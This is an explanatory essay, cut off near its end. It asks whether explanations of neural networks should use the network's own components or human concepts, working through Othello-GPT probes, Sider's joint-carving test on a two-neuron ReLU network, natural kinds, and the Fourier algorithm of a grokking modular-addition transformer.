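# Natural components or human concepts: which terms should explain a neural network?

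## Two ways to choose the terms of an explanation

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs come out right, without anyone writing the rules it follows, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the trained network does. To do this, they must divide the network into parts and name them, but they disagree about where the names should come from. Some think that a network has its own divisions and that a good explanation follows them. Others think that people may divide the network and name its parts in whatever way gives them the understanding they want, as long as the explanation holds up in use.

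### Two explanations of Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games until it could continue a list with legal moves. The training data did not show the board. But it is hard to see how a model could pick legal moves without keeping track of the discs, so the researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

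Someone who looks inside a neural network finds mostly numbers. Training sets Othello-GPT's 25 million weights, which then stay fixed and determine how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Each layer of the network takes in the results of the layers before it and adds its own. These results, called activations, change with every input. At each point in a game, a layer of Othello-GPT has 512 activations, which together form a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed line in that space. To measure an activation vector x along a direction v, one multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products.

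The researchers read these vectors with probes, small classifiers that take in a layer's activations and return one of three labels for each square: black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only measure along directions and compare the results, did poorly. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, recovered the board with high accuracy. One explanation of Othello-GPT, in the terms a human player would use, is that the network keeps a record of the black and white discs in some non-linear form and works out its moves from that record.

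*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later offered a different explanation. It labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and with these new labels linear probes worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy rises from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last three.

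Some algebra shows why such a small change of wording could matter so much. Write m = 1 for a disc of the player to move and m = −1 for an opponent's disc. Write t = 1 when Black is to move and t = −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then the product mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If a network represents m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can form only weighted sums such as am + bt + d, and no choice of a, b and d makes the sum positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two cases of a black disc require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, which together imply d > 0, but the two cases of a white disc require a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, which imply d < 0. A non-linear probe can compute the colour by multiplying m and t, even if the network represents them separately, which would account for the results of 2022.

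Reading a label from the activations does not prove that the network uses it. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change an activation or a weight and watch the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an intervention on a position where some square is empty. Pushing the activations along the direction for "mine" at that square changes the network's predictions to fit a board on which the player to move has a disc there, so the direction helps produce the moves. The colour explanation also allowed some control, since the researchers of 2022 had steered the network's moves in certain situations by altering the board that their non-linear probe had read.

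"Mine" and "yours" are human words too. Othello-GPT is an easy case in that respect, because the terms that fitted the network better were ones any player already knew, though nobody had thought to try them first.

### Starting from the parts or from the concept

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two methods. In reverse engineering, researchers first divide the network into components, then describe what each one does and test the descriptions. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the component that matches it.

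Dividing the network into components is the hard part of reverse engineering. A network has obvious units, such as its neurons (single units, each with one activation), its layers and its attention heads (units that carry information from one position in a text to another). But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these units often don't match any meaningful role. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one role may be spread across many neurons. So researchers look for less obvious components, including directions and circuits (groups of components that work together on a task). They may find something nobody would have thought to look for, but they may also find a component that nobody can describe, or describe one wrongly because they judged it by the few inputs they happened to examine.

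Concept-based work is quicker, and its results are in words that people already understand. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects harmful and harmless ones and trains a probe on the network's activations to tell them apart. But this approach finds only concepts that someone thought to test. A probe can also succeed by using information in the activations that the network never uses, or by doing part of the computation itself, as the non-linear probe for colour may well have done.

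The method a researcher uses is separate from the terms the researcher thinks an explanation should use. Reverse engineering doesn't always produce the network's own terms, nor does concept-based work always produce human ones. In the case of Othello-GPT, researchers found "mine" and "yours" with a probe, by trying a second set of human concepts after the first set had done badly. And a reverse engineer who has found a component must still describe it in words that some reader knows.

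### The component and what it stands for

Much of the writing on this subject relies on the word "feature", which has at least two meanings. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 article on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", where features are inside the network. They also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but also for directions in a network's activation space.

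Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. In Othello-GPT, the vehicle is a direction in the space of 512 activations, and the content is that the disc on a certain square belongs to the player whose turn it is. People use "feature" for both, but what a network represents (dogs, or merely fluffy things?) is a separate question from which part of the network represents it.

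Researchers also disagree about what in a network counts as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions), and nodes in a circuit. The paper attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, connects the two sides by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. The review leaves open what mathematical form the structure takes.

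Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for saying that a component stands for a property. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it. The network must use that information, so that its performance drops if someone removes it. And the activations must be able to misrepresent, which means that altering them can make the network treat an input as having the property when it does not. "Mine" does well on these conditions. The probes show that the activations carry the information. The intervention on the empty square is a case of misrepresentation, since it makes the network choose moves as if a disc were there, and this is also good evidence that the network uses the information.

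Researchers have some choice about both the component and the property. Two of them may agree that a certain direction matters but disagree about what to call it, or they may agree on a property's name but find the property in different parts of the network.

### Ontic and epistemic explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish ontic from epistemic explanations. An *ontic* explanation cites the real parts and causes of the thing it explains. An *epistemic* explanation is meant to make the thing understandable or predictable to somebody, and it may idealise or include items that correspond to nothing real. In their example, someone explains why a pen fell off a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The account goes step by step from cause to effect, as a causal explanation should, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. They also cite network research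 by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained a change in what networks learn during training by the "efficiency" of rival circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this account can be read as epistemic because it relies on a hypothesised measure.

"Othello-GPT keeps track of black and white discs" is a good epistemic explanation because a newcomer can use it to understand roughly what the network does and predict its moves. As an ontic explanation, it is correct only if some component of the network stands for black, and the linear probes of 2022 did not find one.

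Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, an ordinary computer program could store a board of black and white discs and apply the rules of Othello. The program would agree with Othello-GPT wherever the network predicts legal moves correctly, so it would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the network. But its intermediate steps would record the discs' colours, which do not match the network's activations.

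### Natural to what?

People on all sides of this dispute praise terms as natural, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* calls "mine" and "yours" the more natural choice because the rules on legal moves depend only on whose disc is whose. This argument is about Othello, the game the data came from, and would hold even if nobody had trained a network on it.

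The probes and the interventions support a different claim, that the division is natural to this network's computation, meaning that it is present in the activations and later steps depend on it. One claim can be true without the other. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that study a network's activations one layer at a time are likely to find "features of the activations", which account for statistical patterns in the numbers, and to miss "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. Since a network computes its activations from its inputs, a regularity in the data can show up in the activations even if no later step uses it.

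Black and white come naturally to people, because anyone who looks at an Othello board sees the colours first and has to work out whose turn it is.

People can easily follow all of these divisions in this game, but that may not always be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for networks using concepts that people lack, some of which people could learn from a good explanation and some of which might always be out of reach. Other researchers expect networks to settle on the same concepts as they improve, because they all learn from the same world. If they are right, much of the disagreement over terms will shrink on its own.

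### The two positions

One argument for using terms that follow a network's own divisions is that they help people predict its behaviour. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a system will respond to untested inputs, and that only an account of its functional organisation (which parts do what, and how they work together) can provide this. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label on it with the word "phone". Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this mistake, and highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered would not have explained it. The mistake became easy to explain and predict when researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

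Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has such divisions. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Networks make accurate predictions about inputs that were not in their training data, and this too would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to structure in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same argument to a researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's conditions under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be wrong about the mechanism. They conclude that we should be realists about features, as variables in the computation, and that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure,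 which they call its ur-explanation. In an old metaphor that Sharkey and colleagues also use, good terms carve the network at its joints. The metaphysician Theodore Sider has turned this metaphor into a test for terms in general.

Williams and colleagues think the metaphor brings in an undefended assumption that a network has one correct decomposition, whatever the explanation is for. Biologists don't need this assumption. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when explaining a brain circuit, and as a whole mechanism of ion channels opening and closing when explaining the cell. Neither is the one real account, and which level matters depends on what the researcher is trying to do. The same should be true of a network that one person wants to control and another wants to check for deception. Williams and colleagues draw on explanatory pluralism, a position in the philosophy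 of science, to argue that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is still demanding, because a term that fails under intervention is a bad term for a pluralist too.

A related view is common in research on explaining AI systems to the people they affect. Kästner and Crook consider this view incomplete but describe it fairly. It holds that different people need different explanations, and that an explanation should fit the person and the context. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm may want to know what change to the application would have altered the decision. Even an accurate account of directions in activation space would not help them.

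Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader starts with and on what the reader means to do with it, and they call it unfortunate to hope for an explanation free of all human theory. They can still believe in a single ur-explanation if the reader's purposes determine only how much of it to tell and in what words. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single explanation exists.

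## The joint-carving test, tried on a two-neuron network

Anyone who claims that a network has joints needs a way to tell them from divisions that researchers impose. Philosophers have long wanted a way to do this for the world as a whole, and Sider's test is one of their more exact proposals. A network with two hidden neurons is small enough that we can apply the test by hand.

### From Plato's butcher to Sider's book

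The metaphor comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates compares careful thinking to carving meat. Good categories follow divisions that things already have, just as a good butcher cuts an animal at the joints instead of hacking through the bones.

In the twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made it harder to say what this means by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". One could object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and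 "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so they would think "green" was the artificial word. Goodman came to believe that the world has no ready-made divisions.

David Lewis disagreed. He held that only a few properties, the *natural* ones, account for the real similarities between things, whatever language people speak. Sharing a property isn't enough to make things similar, since the members of any collection, however mixed, share at least the property of belonging to it. Naturalness comes in degrees. Negative charge is perfectly natural, green is much less so, and grue is even less so.

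Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) extends this idea from properties to every part of a language, including logical words such as "or" and "there is". He summarises the thesis in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* (2013), a set of replies to his critics. Some concepts match the structure of the world, and a complete description of reality in those concepts would be "the book of the world". Every sentence of a description in concepts like "grue" could be true, and the description could even be equivalent to the book of the world in some sense, but it would still be deficient because its terms would not match the world's structure.

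### Choosing terms and theory together

If two descriptions are equally true, checking them sentence by sentence will not show which has the better terms. Sider starts from a familiar rule in the philosophy of science, that we should believe the simplest theory that explains the evidence. He adds that we should choose the theory and its terms together, as the best pair. The theory should predict as much as possible of what we observe from simple, powerful laws, and we measure its simplicity in its own terms. Physics does well on this test because short laws about mass and charge predict a great deal, while astrology does badly because nobody has found laws about the zodiac that predict anything.

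Cian Dorr, one of the critics, found an apparent loophole. Suppose we replace the word "mass" with "mass\*" throughout the best current theory of physics, where an object's mass\* is the seventeenth root of its mass. The new theory has the same equations in the same arrangement, so it is exactly as simple in its own terms as the old one, and that kind of simplicity can't explain why it is worse.

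One answer is that the new theory is false because it gives 1836 as the ratio of a proton's mass\* to an electron's. That is about the ratio of their masses, while the ratio of their mass\* is only about 1.56. Dorr objects that the test is supposed to explain how we come to know such facts about mass, so it cannot rely on them.

Sider's reply follows Lewis in treating a theoretical term as a name for whatever fits the theory's description. If we have only the new theory to go on, "mass\*" names the quantity that obeys its laws, which is mass, so the new theory is the old one with a different word for mass. If we add that mass\* is the seventeenth root of mass, the enlarged theory is false, because it gives mass\* a proton-to-electron ratio of 1836, which is the ratio for mass and not for its seventeenth root. We could instead keep the definition and correct the laws, so that "force equals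 mass times acceleration" becomes "force equals the seventeenth power of mass\* times acceleration". These laws are true but more complicated, so mass is the better term.

Another of Dorr's examples shows why definitions have to count towards the length of a theory. Let T be the best theory of physics, and call a thing "T-friendly" if T is true. Then "something is T-friendly" looks like a complete theory of physics in three words. Sider answers that the sentence explains almost nothing unless we include the definition of "T-friendly", which contains all of T.

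He admits that he left the test schematic, partly because he didn't know how to make notions like simplicity and explanation precise. In a small enough network, we can do that ourselves.

### Two neurons and a ReLU

The example network has a hidden layer with two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The two sums, x and y, pass through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The next layer computes weighted sums of the results. If an input produces the sums (3, −1), the ReLU turns them into (3, 0).

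Someone else might prefer other terms for the same layer. Turn the two axes by 45 degrees, and describe each point by p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2. No information gets lost, since anyone can recover x and y from p and q. Every statement in the old terms has a translation in the new ones that is just as true, as with "green" and "grue". Here is what the ReLU does to three points in both sets of terms:

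| (x, y) before | (x, y) after | (p, q) before | (p, q) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (1.41, 2.83) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) | (2.83, 2.83) |

Write r for the ReLU. In the old terms, the new x is r(x) and the new y is r(y), and neither rule needs to mention the other neuron. No rule of this kind exists for p. The points (3, −1) and (1, 1) have the same p, 1.41, but after the ReLU it is 2.12 for one and still 1.41 for the other. Nor does one exist for q, because (3, −1) and (4, 0) both start with a q of 2.83 and end with different ones. The correct rules need both numbers:

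new p = ½(r(p + q) + r(p − q))

new q = ½(r(p + q) − r(p − q))

Since p + q = √2·x and p − q = √2·y, anyone who works in p and q has to compute x and y along the way.

The rules are longer when written in p and q than in x and y, even for people who treat p and q as basic and object, as Goodman's speakers would, that x and y are artificial combinations.

Other terms would work as well as x and y if the change to them passes through the ReLU, meaning that changing the terms and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then making some matching change. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), by Godfrey and colleagues, studies such changes for functions in general. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that the only linear changes that pass through the ReLU are those that reorder the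 neurons and multiply each activation by a positive number. Doubling x passes through because r(2x) = 2r(x), but flipping its sign does not, because r(−x) is not −r(x). The test therefore picks out the two axes but leaves their order and units open, much as physicists need the concept of mass but can measure it in any unit. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions used in place of the ReLU, leave only the order open. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the ReLU result to a common type of image classifier, in which a ReLU follows every block of layers.

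The ReLU alone would not rule out a version of Dorr's trick. Let x\* be the seventeenth root of x. Taking this root keeps a number's sign, so the new x\* is r(x\*), which is as short as the original rule. But the next layer adds activations, and a sum like 2x + y contains seventeenth powers when rewritten in the new terms. So we need the weighted sums to exclude x\*, and the ReLU to exclude p and q.

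The joint-carving test can identify a network's parts without showing what they represent. A neuron can count as a natural component under this test and still respond to several unrelated things.

### The same network without the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the next layer receives x and y directly. Suppose it computes 2x + y, which is 5 for the activations (3, −1). In the rotated terms, the same output is about 2.12p + 0.71q, which is again 5 for (1.41, 2.83). The weights that produced x and y from the inputs change to produce p and q instead. If W₁ is the matrix of those weights and W₂ is the matrix of the next layer's weights, then W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) for any rotation R.

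The two theories now have the same form and the same number of weights, and they predict the same outputs, so they tie on the test. Any other angle would do equally well. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron in a network like this could represent any feature without changing what the network computes.

Sider's example of Europe helps explain ties. Suppose "Europe" just names a certain region of the planet. Facts about that region don't depend on anyone's mind, but people could have given the name to many other regions that are no worse as regions, so a statement about Europe's borders partly reflects their choice. Similarly, in the network without a ReLU, statements about p are true or false whatever anyone thinks, but they are about p only because somebody chose it over equally good alternatives.

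Language models contain something close to this case. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. *ARO* (2026) shows that jointly rotating all the weight matrices that read from or write to this stream does not change the function a modern transformer computes. The axes of the stream should then be as arbitrary as p and q.

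In trained models, however, some axes do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It describes a small language model with 12 million parameters in which the effect disappeared when SGD, a simpler algorithm, replaced Adam.

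Whether this breaks the tie depends on what we want the theory to explain. If we only want to explain the outputs, every rotation of the stream is still as good as any other. If we also want to explain the activations, including why a few coordinates take unusually large values, the theory is shorter when written in the original axes. Sider's test requires a theory that predicts the data, so we have to decide what counts as data before we can apply it to a network.

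### Putting a number on simplicity

So far, we have compared the simplicity of rules by eye. That won't work for a large network, which people can re-describe in an unlimited number of ways. We can instead measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write a description in some fixed code. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best theory is the one with the smallest total when we add its own length to the length of the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual data. The theory "Something is T-friendly" would be very short, but nearly all the data would have to go into the corrections.

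For the two-neuron network, suppose we use a code with eight symbols, each three bits long. Two stand for the activations, four stand for r, plus, minus and one half, and two are spare. If we ignore brackets, r(x) and r(y) take four symbols together, or 12 bits. The rules for p and q take ten symbols each, or 60 bits together. Neither theory needs any corrections, so the one in the original terms is 48 bits shorter.

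In another code, the two theories tie, even with the ReLU still in the network. This code drops the symbol r and adds F for the whole rule that gives the new p, and G for the whole rule that gives the new q. Zero takes the remaining place in the code. The rotated theory is then F(p, q) and G(p, q), which takes six symbols. The original theory also takes six, because r(x) equals F(x, 0) and r(y) equals F(y, 0). Each theory therefore takes 18 bits.

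Switching between two general-purpose codes changes the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the number needed to translate between them. That difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can be larger than the difference between the two sets of terms we want to compare. Here, defining F and G in the first code takes 60 bits, and the original terms gave a description only 48 bits shorter.

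*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies description length to explanations of networks, treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the theory. A scientist with noisy measurements has to trade a theory's length against its errors. Researchers who study a network know every weight, so they can set a required accuracy and then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it.

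Gauderis and colleagues split the length of an explanation into two parts. The structural part describes the components and their connections, and the interpretive part matches those components to human concepts. They call the first part objective and the second subjective. A new decomposition improves the explanation only if it shortens the structural part by more than it lengthens the interpretive part.

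Yet the length of the structural description also depends on the choice of code, which reflects a guess about what will need describing. An efficient code gives a three-bit symbol to something with a probability of one in eight and longer symbols to rarer things. Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives short descriptions to the decompositions they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Their proposal rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its data. The formal results don't depend on the conjecture. If it fails for some network, the researchers will find that the search produces no shorter description.

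This seems a sensible way to look for explanations. But a short description in such a code is weak evidence that the description's terms belong to the network, because the measure builds in an expectation about human readers. The same caution applies when researchers score sparse autoencoders by description length.

### Terms that are not fundamental

Sider designed his test to pick out fundamental terms, the ones in which somebody could write the book of the world, not terms for explaining networks. Merricks (2013), in *Three Comments on Writing the Book of the World*, quotes Sider's short list: the terms of basic logic, a term for set membership, whatever terms fundamental physics needs, and the notion of structure itself. Sider also holds that fundamental truths contain only fundamental notions. In his example, God did not need the word "city" to create the world. Presumably God did not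 need "neuron" or "ReLU" either. Taken literally, then, the test makes x no more joint-carving than p.

Sider thinks that there is arguably no joint-carving notion of causation either, and that some disputes about its nature are merely verbal. This is awkward for interpretability, because researchers rely on interventions to test their terms.

It can still be true that a network has neurons and that one activation causes another. Sider argues that even if only subatomic particles exist, fundamentally speaking, "there is an atom of hydrogen" can be a true sentence of English, because an electron and a proton have formed a bond. Claims about neurons and causes can be true in the same way. But we wanted to rank terms that are all non-fundamental, and the test as stated doesn't provide a ranking.

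Lewis's degrees of naturalness might decide between x and p. On a common reading, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in perfectly natural terms, which for a running network would be the terms of the chip's physics. By this standard x is probably more natural than p, since the chip stores a value for x and none for p. But the standard seems to track the structure of the chip rather than the network's computation. It would also rank x above p in the network without a ReLU, where nothing in the computation gives a reason to prefer x, and the ranking might change if someone ran the same network on different hardware.

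Jonathan Schaffer had raised a similar problem for Sider. The sentence "Moore has hands" could be true in a world of particles, but also in a world of fields or of vibrating strings, so a definition of hands in terms of particles would be too narrow. Sider agrees, but he doesn't want to list every possible arrangement either, because the list would explain very little. He suggests a functional definition: a hand is anything with a property that plays a certain role in a pattern of causes and laws. He admits he has no fully satisfactory answer to the whole objection, since some possible worlds may be too strange for any such definition to cover.

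Functional definitions suit neural networks well, because the chips that run them differ far less than those worlds do. We can define x as the number that the system computes from these inputs with these weights and passes through a ReLU to that layer. Every chip that runs the network will contain something in this role. In the network without a ReLU, p has exactly the same kind of role as x, so x and p tie again, as they should.

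In his reply to Schaffer, Sider also concedes that probably nothing has a single correct explanation, because what counts as a good one depends on what we want from it. Linguists might explain why people say that Moore has hands by pointing out that he does, while a metaphysician wants to know what in basic physics lies behind the sentence. Even the metaphysician's question doesn't always have a best answer, though Sider insists that there is still only one correct account of what is fundamental. At the level of neurons, his position seems fairly close to that of Williams and colleagues.

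We can still borrow the form of his test and treat a network as a small world whose physics consists of its weights and functions, as we did in the two-neuron example. But physicists use the test to look for basic laws they don't yet know, and for a network we already have them. The full list of weights predicts every output, but nobody learns much from reading it. Researchers want a shorter theory, in terms such as "mine" and "yours", that leaves a lot out, and the test doesn't show what they can safely leave out.

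### Kinds as stable clusters

Biologists have a similar difficulty. "Tiger" isn't a term in fundamental physics, but it is a much better category than "striped thing", because knowing that an animal is a tiger lets us infer a great deal about it. Philosophers call such categories *natural kinds*. On an older view, all members of a kind share an essence, as all water is H₂O. Species don't seem to have such essences, so Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. A member may lack some of the properties.

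Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps the clusters but drops the requirement that a mechanism hold them together. An elementary particle such as the up quark has a fixed set of properties, and perhaps no mechanism holds them together. He argues that to make inferences, we need the cluster to be stable, so that some of its properties are a good sign of the rest. He compares it to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too. Muhammad Ali Khalidi takes a position between these two. He holds that causes must connect the properties of a kind but need not form a mechanism that maintains them.

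A cluster can be stable under some changes and not under others, and for Slater, which changes matter depends on the field of study. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A, apparently because the small group who crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed this pattern, but an emergency room doctor can rely on it because nothing the doctor does today would change it.

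Components of networks fit this account well. In Othello-GPT, a probe can read the direction for "mine" at a given square, and intervening along that direction changes the predicted moves. The direction counts as a kind if finding one of these properties is a good reason to expect the other across the positions we care about. The same direction might therefore count as a kind for someone who studies ordinary games but not for someone who also needs the properties to occur together on deliberately strange inputs.

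This leaves room for people's interests, but Slater says that we can't "define nature's joints into existence". Once we have settled what we need a category for, whether the properties cluster well enough is a matter of fact that we can get wrong. He also thinks that some kinds, such as electrons, would belong in any field that studies nature, whatever its aims.

Suppose the layer after the ReLU in the two-neuron network adds the two activations. Someone who only wants to track the output needs just the new p, because the output is always √2 times as large, while someone predicting what the ReLU will do needs x and y. Their purposes differ, but p doesn't predict what the ReLU will do, whatever someone's purpose is.

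In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty thinks that if something is a kind because it is useful for human inferences, then kinds depend on us, and accounts like Slater's are conventionalist even when their defenders call them realist. He doesn't think this is a disaster, since a conventionalist about kinds can still be a realist about other things. Slater grants that his account has some distinctly non-realist features, but says he cares more about keeping the idea that we can classify things well or badly.

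This disagreement changes very little for most work on networks. A researcher who accepts Chakravartty's argument can run the same probes and interventions and trust the results as much as before. The disagreement matters more to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because their single ur-explanation requires the network's divisions to exist whether or not anyone has a use for them.

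## A network that learned modular addition

Some of the best evidence that a network can have components of its own comes from a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 50 + 70 makes 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

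### Addition as rotation

The network turns each of its inputs, a and b, into a vector. Attention heads combine the vectors, a layer of 512 neurons with a ReLU processes the result, and the output weights assign a score to each possible answer c. The network's answer is the c with the highest score.

Imagine a dial with 113 marks. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a marks around the dial, which may take several full turns. We can write its position as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, or as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds in four steps:

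1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), at a few different frequencies.
2. It combines these into the coordinates of a + b, following two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It scores each possible answer c by how close c is to a + b on the dial:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

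4. It adds up each answer's scores at all the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To work out 50 + 70 at frequency 14, we first place the inputs on the dial. Since 14 × 50 is 700, or six full turns and 22 marks, 50 sits at mark 22. In the same way, 70 sits at mark 76. Their coordinates are (0.341, 0.940) and (−0.468, −0.884). The identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

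0.341 × (−0.468) − 0.940 × (−0.884) = 0.67

0.940 × (−0.468) + 0.341 × (−0.884) = −0.74

This is mark 98, which is 22 + 76. The number 7 is also at mark 98, because 14 × 7 = 98. Its score is therefore 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 apart from rounding.

One frequency isn't enough in practice, because the wrong answers 15 and 23 sit at marks 97 and 96 and score almost as well. The other frequencies place these numbers elsewhere on the dial. Here are the scores of all three answers, with every frequency counting equally:

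| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies. The weights that turn inputs into vectors substantially used only six, and later parts of the network used only five of those. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for most of each neuron's variation. A weighted sum of five cosines, of the form in step 3, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

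To test whether the network relies on these waves, the researchers removed some of them and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answers. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

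They repeated the test on four networks trained from other random starting points. Each network used its own three or four frequencies, and again it failed when those were removed and improved when the rest were removed.

The key frequencies also helped explain the grokking. When the researchers kept only these frequencies at earlier stages of training, the loss on new sums started to fall well before the full network improved. The network had been building its general method while it still relied on memorised answers, and its performance jumped when it shed them. This is good evidence for the terms, because the researchers had found them in the finished network and they explained its history too. They don't give a way to predict grokking, though, because nobody knew which frequencies to track until training was over.

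### Terms from mathematics

A person would add 50 and 70 digit by digit, carry where necessary, and subtract 113 if the total was too large. Someone who started from human concepts would probably have trained a probe to detect a carry or a total above 112. The probe might have worked, but neither step appears in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

Sines and cosines are human concepts in that mathematicians have used them for centuries, but hardly anyone would think to add whole numbers with them. The researchers adopted them because they made the network simple to describe, which is roughly the criterion in Sider's test. The account above uses a few identities and five frequencies, while a table of the network's answers has 12,769 entries.

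We can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves, just as we could rewrite x and y as p and q in the two-neuron network, so the rewriting proves nothing unless the result is simpler. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a case where the result wasn't simpler. Earlier researchers had applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, found all the frequencies present, and concluded that multiplication needs a different and less interpretable algorithm.

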